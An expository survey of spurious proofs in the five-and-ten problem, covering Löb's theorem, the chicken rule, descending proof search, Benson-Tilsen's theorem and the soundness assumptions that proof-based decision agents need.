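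Soundness rules out some misleading proofs. If a sound S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1000" and the agent takes action 1, then U() must return 1000. Soundness therefore guarantees the proved payoff of the action the agent takes, but the spurious proof concerns the action it does not take. Fallenstein uses this difference to separate vulnerable agents from safe ones. A "satisficer" takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. It does not use implications about the other actions, so with a sound S it never takes the five dollars. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work on self-modifying AI have this structure. Maximisers and meliorizers have to compare actions, so soundness is not enough to protect them from spurious proofs.

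Another objection, made in reply to *pitfalls with proofs*, a post about a robot that obeys any proof that it will take a certain action, is that no consistent system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ. This is correct, by Gödel's second theorem, but the argument needs the implication for only one sentence. S can prove that case from the agent's program, without assuming anything about its own reliability, because the program performs the action if the search finds the proof, and performing the action makes the sentence true. If an agent's action doesn't depend on the proof in this way, the objection holds and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

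The same critic pointed out that the sentence has to describe the agent's response to one specific proof, so the proof would have to refer to itself. Slepnev's first attempt failed for this reason, and he introduced Q() to avoid the problem.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the spurious-proof argument depends on how the agent searches for proofs. If the agent acts on the first proof that ranks the two actions, a proof of "5 for action 1, 0 for action 2" may exist but have no effect, because the agent may already have stopped at a proof that favours the ten dollars. S would have to rule this out before it could prove that the agent takes action 1. If the agent instead looks only for that one sentence, that step is valid, but the agent "has been hard-coded" to seek an arbitrary statement, so its poor performance is unsurprising.

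This criticism is right for an agent whose search order is unspecified, and Benson-Tilsen marks this gap with his two asterisks. It doesn't affect his own agent, which considers every payoff on its lists, treats both actions alike and still takes the five dollars if the lists begin with 5 and 0. Slepnev's Q() fits the critic's description of a hard-coded search. The agent in *Embedded Agency* comes close, since it accepts many different sentences but all of them favour the five dollars. Someone added in a reply under the post that knowing one's action differs from taking it, because a program can respond to a proof of A()=1 by taking action 2. The chicken rule uses this freedom by having the agent take any action that S proves it will not take.

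In the plain five-and-ten problem, a fair search probably finds the natural proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent takes the ten dollars if it looks for any ranking of the two actions, shortest proofs first, because both natural implications have very short proofs. They add that spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace U() with a program that gives the same payoffs but is harder to predict, only the natural proofs get longer. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* similarly says, in a reply to a commenter, that a simple world probably yields the correct proof first and that the danger of a spurious one increases as the world becomes more complicated.

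These remarks make the failure plausible, but they don't prove it for an agent that simply lists proofs in order of length. Orthonormal asked under Slepnev's post whether someone could write a world program that forces such an agent to find the spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. A commenter called gRR proposed several candidates. Slepnev objected to an early one that S could not establish that the spurious sentence is true if provable, because the agent might find another proof first. Another attempt relied on two sentences that were supposed to exclude each other, but Slepnev pointed out that both are true when A()=2 and U()=0. The discussion ended without a working example.

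The agent in Slepnev's 2010 post is less vulnerable to spurious proofs because it finishes its search before it acts. If S is consistent, a spurious proof of a low payoff for action 2 does no harm once the agent has also found the natural proof of 10. But if the better branch contains a long enough computation, the natural proof exceeds the agent's length limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

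Instead of repairing the proof search, some readers would always give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that S can no longer prove that it will not take the ten dollars. Slepnev replied that this remedy fails where the world contains copies of the agent. If each copy has its own source of randomness, the agent learns nothing about the others from a random change in one, and it ends up with something close to causal decision theory. If all the copies share one source, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent which is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole Löbian argument on the assumption that it does.

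### Proof length as a test

The natural proofs in the simple problem are a few lines long, while a spurious proof has to use Löb's theorem. This suggested that proof length might distinguish the two. Garrabrant conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. He left "much shorter" and "what would happen" informal.

Slepnev's long computation doesn't refute this conjecture. A short proof that the agent does not take action 2 gives short proofs of both "A()=2 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=10", since both follow from the false antecedent. Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the test is inconclusive. At best, the test would sometimes have given an agent reason to distrust its proofs, but it would not have shown the utility of taking the ten dollars.

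However, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world whose payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, and in which PA proves the intuitively wrong implication but not the right one. In a version with a limit n on the agent's proof search, PA proves both. The length of the wrong implication's proof grows only with the logarithm of n, while every proof of the right one is longer than n. An agent that trusted the shorter proof would reach the wrong conclusion, however large the difference in length.

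*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the idea by adding true background facts, such as the consistency of PA, to the supposition that the agent takes the action. These premises may contradict each other, in which case every conclusion follows from them, but some conclusions have much shorter proofs than others. The revised test compares these proof lengths. An update to the post reports a counterexample to this version too. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It has to generalise the notion of a probability distribution to get definite answers about impossible worlds.

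### Reasoning about a modified copy

If the false antecedent causes the trouble, the agent could avoid it by reasoning about a different program. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent number its decisions. To evaluate action *a* in decision *n*, the agent considers a copy of itself that differs only in taking *a* immediately when it reaches decision *n*. The agent then looks for a proof that one of these copies gets the highest expected utility, and takes that copy's action.

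This works in the five-and-ten problem. The copy for action 2 returns 2, so a world that contains it pays 10, and S can prove this from the text. A proof that the original agent returns 1 has no bearing on the copy. The implication about the ten dollars no longer has a false antecedent, so the Löbian argument lacks its starting premise.

The difficulty is deciding which part of the world to replace with the copy. A commenter observed that the proposal brings back a clean boundary between the decision process and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point that people who find the five-and-ten problem easy from the outside are imagining putting a different agent into it, which means they have already divided the world into an agent and a world with a gap for it, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. Slepnev and Nesov used proofs to avoid such a division.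 In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs its own program P(), replacing A() with a modified copy leaves P() unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes and misses the million, as a causal decision theorist would.

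## The rule of taking any action proved impossible

A spurious proof about an action often relies on a proof that the agent will not take it. Under Nesov's repair, if S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he recalls working out the rule in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gives a much neater result there. Slepnev's post presents that result and calls the rule "playing chicken with the universe", so it is usually known as the chicken rule.

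The agent works in three steps:

```
def A():
    for each action a:                       # step 1: the chicken rule
        if S proves "A()≠a":
            return a
    for each action a:                       # step 2
        find a u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest u     # step 3
```

With the oracle, the agent needs no limit on the length of proofs. Slepnev wanted to remove the limit from his 2010 agent because it was an arbitrary constant that the world program didn't determine. But without a limit, a search might stop at a spurious proof before it reached the natural one, which the chicken rule is meant to prevent.

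### The two lemmas

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, where action 1 takes the big box alone and action 2 takes both boxes.

Lemma 1: S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". Both follow from the text of U() alone.

Lemma 2 states that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S also proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". By Lemma 1, S already proves that A()=1 implies a different utility, so S would prove A()≠1. In step 1 the agent would find this proof and return 1, unless it had already found a proof of A()≠2 and returned 2. Either way, it would take an action that S had proved it does not take, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument covers action 2 and every other number.

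The end of Lemma 2 relies on the soundness of S. If S is sound, the agent finds nothing in step 1, finds exactly the two utilities of Lemma 1 in step 2, and takes only the big box. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of "A()=2 implies U()=0" would combine with the natural proof of "A()=2 implies U()=10" to prove A()≠2. The agent would then take the ten dollars, making that theorem false. A sound S therefore has no such spurious proof, and the agent takes the ten dollars by comparing the utilities in step 2.

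Slepnev first wrote that a rival utility would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a commenter called Misha objected. If S proves A()≠a for the first action the agent checks, S can also prove A()=a from the steps of the agent's run, so S is inconsistent. For a later action, those steps include the oracle answering "no" about an earlier action. A consistent S cannot prove that the oracle answers "no", so it might prove the false sentence A()≠a without proving A()=a. The argument therefore needs a stronger assumption than consistency, though it does not need full soundness.

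S cannot prove Lemma 2 either, because the lemma states that certain sentences are unprovable. Another commenter suspected that this undermines the result, and argued that only an unsound system could contain Slepnev's proof. Any system that proves A()=1 also proves A()≠2, and an agent that found a proof of A()≠2 would take both boxes. The objection confuses S with the outer theory, in which we carry out the proof. If S is PA, the outer theory can be ZFC, which proves Sound(PA). ZFC then proves A()=1 and PA does not, and the agent asks the oracle only about PA. An agent that searches ZFC would do just as well if ZFC is sound, but we would then have to assume that soundness in our own proof.

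For Slepnev, the rule makes it possible to define the best action in a deterministic world as the one that S proves to be optimal, if there is one. The agent returns that action. Nesov described the effect more generally. Since S refutes none of the sentences A()=a, adding any one of them to S as an axiom gives a consistent theory. Each action thus has a consistent theory of its consequences, although only one of these theories is true. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped. One could get similar theories by replacing A() throughout the world with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse, but that requires finding every copy of A(), which was the original problem. An agent with the chicken rule makes itself opaque to S without any such replacement, but someone studying another program from outside cannot use the rule to make that program opaque.

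### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein get the same protection without a separate rule. Their agent has a finite list of possible outcomes, goes through it from best to worst, and acts on the first proof it finds. Written for actions and utilities, the descending search is:

```
def A():
    for each utility u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a:
            if S proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
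                return a
    return the first action
```

If S proves A()≠a, it also proves "A()=a implies U()=u" for the highest u on the list, so the agent acts during the first round. If S is sound, the agent can't take a, so it takes some other action b for which S has also proved the highest utility, and it gets that utility. Therefore, a sound S can prove that the agent won't take an action only when the agent gets the best outcome.

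The agent also gets at least the highest utility that S proves for any action. Because S is sound, the agent gets the utility stated in the implication it acts on. If S proved a higher utility for some other action, the agent would have found that proof earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein claim slightly more, that PA never proves A()≠a for any a. This is too strong. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem first asks whether action 2 yields 10, the oracle answers "yes", S can verify the run, and S proves both A()=2 and A()≠1. This does no harm, because the agent takes the ten dollars. Soares and Fallenstein also derive their claim from the consistency of PA, whereas the argument above uses soundness.

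The worked example is a case of blackmail. A researcher has the agent's original source code and a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. The agent can deactivate the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent's policies are Pay and Refuse, and its possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150.

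The agent first asks whether S proves that Pay leads to 0. S proves that Pay leads to −100, so if it also proved that Pay leads to 0, it would prove that the agent does not pay. The agent would then pay, and S would be unsound. The oracle therefore answers "no". Next, the agent asks whether S proves that Refuse leads to 0. The researcher predicts the agent by reasoning about the same program, so if the agent refuses, the researcher foresees this and never releases the virus. S proves this, so the agent refuses. A causal decision theorist in the agent's place treats the researcher's copy as independent of its own choice, so it pays.

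This protection works only if the agent acts on the result of its own search. The program that always returns Low, which Soares and Fallenstein call "const Low", lacks it. If we run the descending search from outside to find that program's best choice, the search may still select Med instead of High, because S proves that the program does not return Med.

If the searching program were the agent, returning Med would make "A()≠Med" false, so a sound S could not have proved it. But const Low returns Low whatever the search returns, so "A()≠Med" stays true, S stays sound, and the search's answer is still wrong. A separate chicken rule in the search would fail in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to speak of what would happen if const Low chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

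### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

The descending search protects the agent only through its order. Benson-Tilsen answers whether other orders would also protect the agent of the previous section, which goes down a list of payoffs for each action and stores the first one that S proves.

He assumes that the world is transparent, which means that S proves the true payoff of every action. He also assumes that it is behavioural, which means that any two programs that take the same action receive the same payoff. He admits that in such a world the agent could avoid the problem by proving what other programs would receive for each action. He studies proofs about A() itself because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction.

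Let t(a) be the true payoff of action a, and f(a) the first payoff on its list. The agent always stores one or the other. The theorem uses three definitions, with ties again going to the higher-numbered action:

- b is above a if t(b) is greater than t(a). Otherwise b is below a.
- a dominates b if both t(a) and f(a) are greater than f(b).
- a is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates a.

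The theorem states that exactly one action is safe, and that the agent takes it. The proof applies Löb's theorem twice.

First, the agent never takes a dominated action. Suppose a dominates b. If S proves that the agent does not take b, then S proves every payoff for b, and the agent stores f(b). The number it stores for a, whether t(a) or f(a), is greater than f(b), so the agent does not take b. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves □(A()≠b) → A()≠b, and by Löb's theorem S proves A()≠b. Since S is sound, the agent does not take b.

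Second, the action the agent takes dominates every action above it. Suppose the agent takes a, although b is above a and a does not dominate b. By soundness, it stored t(a) for a. It cannot have stored t(b) for b, or it would have preferred b. So it stored f(b), which is less than t(a). Since a does not dominate b, f(a) is less than f(b). S can therefore prove that if A()≠a is provable, the agent stores f(a) and f(b) and rejects a. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ A()≠a, which contradicts soundness.

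The action taken is therefore safe. No other action can be, because a safe action dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for the five-dollar action begins with 5 and the list for the ten-dollar action begins with 0. The true payoff of the five-dollar action is also 5, so it dominates the ten-dollar action and is the safe one. Safety describes how the agent behaves, not whether the action is good.

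If every list instead starts with a symbol that counts as greater than every number, no action dominates any other, and the only safe action is the one with the highest true payoff. The symbol works like the chicken rule. If S proved A()≠a, the agent would store the symbol for a and would then take some action because of a proof that it yields an impossible payoff, so S would be unsound. If there is a highest possible payoff, it can replace the symbol.

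Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other order guarantees the best action. Suppose that some possible payoff is greater than f(b), the lowest of the first payoffs. Another action might yield that payoff and so dominate b. The agent would then reject b even if b yielded a still higher payoff, which the argument assumes is possible. With a finite set of payoffs there is a small exception: the list of the highest-numbered action may begin with the second-highest payoff. Since that action wins ties, only an action that yields the highest payoff could dominate it, and the agent would lose nothing by taking that one.

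### Self-knowledge and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen does not much like the strategy his corollary supports, because an agent that plays chicken seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". If S is sound, it cannot prove what an agent with the explicit rule will do. A proof that the agent takes action 2 would yield a proof that it does not take action 1, and the agent would then take action 1. Benson-Tilsen sees the corollary as some small evidence that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs cannot avoid this loss of self-knowledge. An agent that is uncertain about logical facts might avoid it, but the obvious probabilistic version of the rule has its own difficulties.

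A commenter under Slepnev's post wanted an agent that could sometimes prove its decision in advance, and proposed dropping step 1 and having step 3 ignore any action that S proves the agent will not take. Nesov answered that such an agent lets S's proofs determine its action. If S proves A()=1, the agent ignores the other actions, whatever their utilities, and takes action 1. He called this fatalist decision-making because the agent follows a prediction of its action without a reason to prefer that action. With the chicken rule, a sound S proves no such prediction, so the agent chooses by comparing utilities.

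Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule from its own source code if it could, and leaves the question open. The agent might delete the rule even though it never fires and protects the agent from spurious proofs. S cannot prove that the rule never fires, and it cannot prove what a successor with the rule would do. Suppose that the successor will face the five-and-ten problem, and that S proves that a successor without the rule would take the five dollars. The agent then has a proved payoff of five dollars for deleting the rule and may have none for keeping it. If it acts on the best proved payoff, it may delete the rule, although keeping it would have earned ten dollars.

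### When an action has no provable outcome

The agent gives up if it cannot find a utility for some action. Slepnev hoped that the worlds in which it succeeds would roughly match the informal class of "fair" decision problems, but he had no strong argument for this. In a fair problem, only the agent's action affects the utility. A world that rewards the agent for running a particular algorithm is therefore unfair. He considered such worlds a poor test, because for any decision theory one can design a world that punishes it.

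One commenter proposed that the agent count an action as worth 0 if S proves no utility for it. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the agent optimal in such a world. The descending search has a similar weakness. It needs a proof for only one action, so it can still choose where Slepnev's agent gives up, but it may take an action that provably yields five dollars when another would yield ten without a proof that it does. Soares and Fallenstein expect proofs to be missing in worlds with real randomness, and also where other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

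The failure can occur with two agents that differ only in the order of their checks in step 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent with the chicken rule cooperates with an exact copy of itself, because S proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

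Suppose agent A checks defection first and its opponent B checks cooperation first. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so A would defect, B would cooperate, and A would get 3. S can prove this conditional statement. If S proved that defecting gives A some payoff other than 3, S could therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot do. So 3 is the only payoff S can prove for A's defection. By the same reasoning, 0 is the only payoff S can prove for B's cooperation.

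Suppose A nevertheless finds a payoff for each of its actions. Cooperating could get it at most 2, so it defects, and by soundness it receives 3. B must then cooperate, which it does only if it has found that cooperating pays more than defecting. But cooperating gets B 0, and defecting would get it at least 1. So A cannot have found both payoffs, and it gives up in a game where two identical agents would have earned 2 each. Slepnev had claimed success only for identical agents and said he had no good solution for the others. The failure is still awkward for the chicken rule, because an apparently arbitrary detail of the program determines whether the agent can act.

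### Proofs about things that go with the action

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious proofs can still arise indirectly. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. We might prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. We could also prove that if it chooses 10, it pictures a 10. If it chose 10, it would then picture both numbers, a contradiction from which any payoff for choosing 10 would follow. A second version replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor, whose forecast we derive from the scans and the predictor's design. According to the post, the chicken rule does nothing in either case, because nobody has proved anything about the choice itself.

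This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If S proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing a 10, then S also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports that proof, however indirect it is, so the agent chooses 10. A sound S therefore cannot prove both premises. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious payoff but miss the proof that it will not choose 10.

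The post also criticizes the rule as a "hack" because it blocks one kind of contradiction without explaining what it means to suppose that an agent does something it does not do. Nesov's theories, one for each action, partly explain this, but they exist only for an agent that plays chicken, and const Low shows how little they help with any other program.

### Variants without the oracle

The same rule can protect an agent without an oracle from spurious proofs. The agent considers each action a in turn and searches the proofs of S in order of length until it finds a utility for a. If it finds a proof of A()≠a first, it takes a immediately. The agent is an ordinary program, so if it took a for this reason, a trace of its run would give a proof of A()=a in S, and S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore has no proof of A()≠a shorter than the shortest proof of a utility for a. Any spurious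 proof that first derives A()≠a is longer than that derivation, so the agent stops before reaching it.

A short spurious proof might work without first proving A()≠a. Combining it with the natural proof would then prove A()≠a, but the combined proof might be too long for the agent to have found. The agent can guard against this by continuing to look for proofs of A()≠a well after it has found a utility, though this makes the search longer.

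*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* also omits the rule. It starts from a technical flaw in step 3, where the agent compares utilities. Even with an oracle, no general method can decide whether two real numbers are equal, so the agent may be unable to tell which action is best. The post's agent spends a fixed time listing proofs of "A()=a implies U()≥u", where u is a rational number, and takes the action with the highest u. If S is sound and the search is long enough, the agent takes only the big box in Newcomb's problem, for much the same reason as Slepnev's 2010 agent: it receives at least the highest u it has found.

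A commenter suggested replacing the time limit with a better stopping rule, under which the agent finds upper and lower bounds on the payoff of each action and acts as soon as the ranges no longer overlap. But S might quickly prove A()≠1, and then use this to prove that taking the big box alone yields exactly 0. The ranges would no longer overlap, and the agent would take both boxes. The commenter replied that adding the chicken rule would prevent this, and later said the original proposal was useful mainly because it avoids the chicken rule, although it needs a time limit.

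An idealised agent also cannot drop the limit and survey every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()≥u" at once. Such an agent needs a response, such as an error message, for when there is no highest u. If S proves that the agent returns the error message, then S proves that it takes none of the actions, and therefore proves "A()=a implies U()≥u" for every action a and every u. There is then no highest u, so the agent returns the error message. This argument can be formalised in S, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent returns the error message, and the agent therefore returns it.

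## What must be assumed about the formal system

The chicken rule and the descending search protect an agent only if S is sound, or close to it. We assume this in an outer theory, where we prove what the agent does. The agent only checks what S proves. In simple worlds a much weaker assumption is enough, but no consistent S can prove even that one about itself.

### Why S cannot repeat our proof

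When the formal system S is PA, ZFC proves that the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* takes only the big box in Newcomb's problem. PA can express the whole argument but does not prove this conclusion.

From the text of the programs, PA proves that if it proves neither A()≠1 nor A()≠2, then the agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the big box. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that this condition holds, because it cannot prove of any sentence that the sentence is unprovable in PA. ZFC proves Sound(PA), which lets it prove the condition and conclude that the agent takes the big box.

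If S is ZFC, the proof fails at the same point in ZFC, and the outer theory needs an extra axiom such as Sound(ZFC). No single outer theory avoids this problem for every S. One commenter asked for a sound theory that proves A()=1 for every sound S in which the two payoffs are provable. Such a theory would have to prove A()=1, and hence A()≠2, about the agent that searches that very theory. This agent would then take both boxes, making the theorem false.

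The commenter also suggested using "common sense" as both S and the outer theory, because in common sense an implication does not hold merely because its antecedent is false. The reply was that nobody had described such an inference system for the agent to search, and that keeping S separate from the outer theory already removes the contradiction.

Some mathematicians do not take the extra axiom for granted. In *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC (platonic)*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Weaver (2009) defended his suggestion that ZFC may be consistent but not arithmetically sound. Thomas Forster had pointed out that if ZFC is sound as a theory of sets, its arithmetical theorems are true. Weaver agreed, but this settles the matter only for someone who believes that a canonical world of sets satisfying the axioms really exists. Anyone else has to assume the arithmetical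 soundness of ZFC separately.

### How much the chicken rule needs

Soundness covers every arithmetical sentence, but the chicken rule is not triggered as long as S refutes none of the agent's actions. The discussion under Slepnev's post worked out what this narrower condition requires for an agent with two actions. Let a be the action that the agent checks first and b the one it checks second.

If S proves A()≠a, it also proves A()=a by tracing the agent's run, so S is inconsistent. S can formalise this argument about itself, which gives S ⊢ Con(S) → ¬□(A()≠a). Now suppose that S proves A()≠b:

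1. S ⊢ □(A()≠b). Necessitation.
2. S ⊢ Con(S) → ¬□(A()≠a). This is the formalised result about a.
3. S ⊢ Con(S) → A()=b. The agent passes over a, finds the proof of A()≠b and takes b.
4. S ⊢ ¬Con(S). Line 3 and A()≠b.

S may still be consistent in this case, but S+Con(S), which adds Con(S) to S as an axiom, is not. So if S+Con(S) is consistent, the rule never fires. Slepnev's second lemma then holds, because if S proved two different payoffs for one action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action. So in Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem, the single arithmetical sentence Con(S+Con(S)) can replace the assumption that S is sound.

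We can define the agent without an oracle, as a formula of arithmetic that refers to itself through the diagonal lemma. The reasoning about both actions remains the same.

Each further action requires a stronger consistency assumption. If S refutes the action that the agent checks third, the same reasoning shows that S+Con(S+Con(S)) is inconsistent, and so on down the list. Σ1-soundness is enough for all of them. The sentence ¬Con(S) is Σ1, and it is false if S is Σ1-sound, so S doesn't prove it and S+Con(S) is consistent. Adding the true sentence Con(S) to a Σ1-sound theory leaves it Σ1-sound, so we can repeat the argument for each further action.

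### A consistent system that misleads the agent

Assuming that the formal system is consistent is not enough. Let S be PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is S, but S proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that every sentence is provable in S, including A()≠a. From this and the agent's program, S proves that the agent takes a in step 1, that is, A()=a, and hence A()≠b.

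S is consistent and proves A()=a. The oracle therefore correctly answers "no" when the agent asks whether S proves A()≠a, and "yes" when it asks whether S proves A()≠b. The agent then takes b without considering any payoffs, so S's theorem that the agent takes a is false.

Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem checks the big box alone first, so with this S it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the five dollars if it checks the ten-dollar action first. If it checks the five-dollar action first, it takes the ten dollars, but only because it checked that action second. S alone determines whether the rule fires and on which check, so every two-action agent that uses this S takes whichever action it checks second.

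The descending search has the same weakness. Suppose its payoffs are 1,000, 10 and 5, and it tests a before b for each payoff. It first tests whether S proves that A()=a implies a payoff of 1,000. S proves that this test succeeds and that the agent therefore takes a. In fact the test fails, because S can derive from the world's text that a does not yield 1,000. The search then tests whether S proves that A()=b implies a payoff of 1,000. S does prove this, since S refutes A()=b, and the agent takes b.

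Slepnev's 2010 agent, which searches for proofs up to a length limit and uses no oracle, still takes the big box with this S if the limit is high enough. Consistency suffices for this agent because S can prove each step of an ordinary program's run. An agent with an oracle needs the stronger assumption because a consistent S cannot verify the oracle's "no" and may even disprove it.

The order of the checks also affects what the outer theory must contain. If b is the better action, the consistency of S is enough to ensure that even the agent with the oracle takes b. It does so by comparing payoffs if S+Con(S) is consistent, and by the chicken rule if it isn't. If a is the better action and S is consistent, the agent takes a only if S+Con(S) is also consistent. When S is ZFC, the outer theory ZFC+Con(ZFC) then cannot prove that the agent takes a, because it would be proving its own consistency.

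Logicians dispute how well the sentence Con(S) expresses consistency. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that "PA is consistent" is equivalent in PA to a series of sentences, and that the single sentence Con(PA), which covers all derivations at once, is strictly stronger. Proving the weaker notion of consistency in S wouldn't help the agent. PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves, for each particular number, that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in the extended theory, but the agent still takes b. The agent's behaviour depends on the single sentence Con(S), because a "no" from the oracle concerns all proofs at once.

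### False axioms and false payoffs

A false axiom in a system S need not make S+Con(S) inconsistent. For example, let S be PA together with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose that ZFC is in fact consistent. The added axiom is then a false Σ1 sentence. Let T be ZFC with the same added axiom, which is consistent by the second incompleteness theorem. T proves that the natural numbers satisfy every axiom of S, so it proves Con(S) and everything else that S+Con(S) proves. Since T is consistent, S+Con(S) is too.

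An agent with two actions that searches this S never plays chicken. It takes the big box in Newcomb's problem and the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem, where PA alone proves the payoffs. But consider a world whose payoff depends on the false axiom:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
    if ZFC proves 0=1:        # the world asks the oracle
        return 1000
    return 0
```

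S proves that action 2 yields 1,000, so the agent takes it and gets nothing. If the 1,000 and the 0 are swapped, S proves that action 2 yields 0, and the agent takes the 10, although action 2 would have paid 1,000. Both implications that the agent compares in the swapped version are true, since the one about action 2 has a false antecedent. An agent that searches for proofs in PA gives up in the first world, because PA proves no payoff for action 2. In the swapped world it takes the 10 as well, although PA has no false axiom, because PA proves that action 2 yields 0. This follows because PA can show that if the agent takes action 2, ZFC is inconsistent. If the chicken rule made the agent take action 2, PA or PA+Con(PA) would be inconsistent, and so would ZFC. Otherwise the agent must have found a proof in PA that action 2 yields 1,000. ZFC could then prove that the agent takes action 2 and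 gets 1,000, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which only an inconsistent ZFC can prove.

Each assumption in the table implies those above it. The examples in the last column rely on the assumption that ZFC is consistent.

| Assumption about S | What it guarantees | A system that satisfies it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Con(S) | The chicken rule does not fire on the first check | PA + "PA is inconsistent" |
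| Con(S+Con(S)) | It does not fire on the second check either | PA + "ZFC is inconsistent" |
| Σ1-soundness | It never fires, however many actions there are | PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence" |
| Sound(S) | The agent also gets the payoff it proved for its action | |

### Soundness as an axiom

We could try to give the agent the assumption we make about it by adding Sound(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom. Call the resulting system S′. S′ proves that ZFC is consistent, so it proves that ¬Con(ZFC) is false. By Sound(ZFC), ZFC does not prove this false sentence, so S′ also proves that ZFC+Con(ZFC) is consistent. From this, S′ can prove that Slepnev's agent takes the big box when it searches ZFC.

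An agent that searches S′ can thus predict an agent that searches ZFC, but the chicken rule keeps it from predicting itself. To predict the agent that searches S′, we need to add Sound(S′), or at least Con(S′+Con(S′)), and the resulting theory cannot predict an agent that searches that theory. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* shows that even a much stronger outer theory is not always enough to predict a related agent whose later searches use stronger systems.

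The same difficulty arises when an agent builds a successor. If the agent requires a proof that the successor's system is sound, it has to give the successor a weaker system than its own, and the successor has to do the same when it builds its own successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 work on self-modifying AI.

A system that asserts its own soundness would end the regress, but it would be inconsistent. The diagonal lemma lets us define such a system R as ZFC plus the axiom "every arithmetical sentence that R proves is true". R then proves □φ → φ for every arithmetical sentence φ, where □ means provability in R. The Open Logic Project, an open textbook, calls sentences of this form reflection principles and notes that they hold in general only for sound theories. By Löb's theorem, R therefore proves every arithmetical sentence, including 0=1.

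An agent that searches R for a proof of A()≠a finds one, because R proves everything, so it takes a regardless of a's utility. Asserting only consistency doesn't help. If the axiom states that the whole system, including this axiom, proves no contradiction, then the system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem applied to ⊥, and the agent again takes a. An agent that searches PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" takes b.

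### Acting on "if my system is consistent"

Another proposal keeps the axioms of S but has the agent take an action if S proves "if S is consistent, this action is best". S proves "Con(S) implies φ" exactly when S+Con(S) proves φ, so this agent is equivalent to the original agent searching for proofs in T = S+Con(S).

This change does not remove spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen's agent for the five-and-ten problem tests a payoff of 5 first for taking the five dollars and a payoff of 0 first for taking the ten. If the agent searches for proofs in T instead of S, his derivation still works with provability in T, because T also satisfies the derivability conditions. T therefore proves A()=1, and the agent takes the five dollars.

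The condition is about whether S is consistent, but the spurious proof depends on how the agent responds to the proofs it finds. MIRI's *New report* (2015) attributes the field's interest in Löb's theorem to this kind of self-reference, in which an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. The report announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem.

Adding the chicken rule helps only if the rule searches T as well. Suppose the rule searches S, checks the ten-dollar action first, and otherwise leaves Benson-Tilsen's agent to compare payoffs that T proves. Because Con(S) is an axiom of T, T proves that the rule does not fire on the ten dollars. Now suppose, reasoning in T, that A()=1 is provable in T. Then the agent takes the five dollars, either because the rule fires on them or, if it doesn't, because 5 exceeds the spurious 0 for the ten dollars. So T proves that if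 A()=1 is provable in T, then A()=1. By Löb's theorem, T proves A()=1, and the agent takes the five dollars even if S is sound.

If the rule and the comparison both search T, a two-action agent is safe as long as T+Con(T) is consistent. That is a stronger assumption than the consistency of S+Con(S), which was enough before. The change also doesn't help an agent whose S is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Its S refutes Con(S), so T is inconsistent, and the agent now takes a instead of b.

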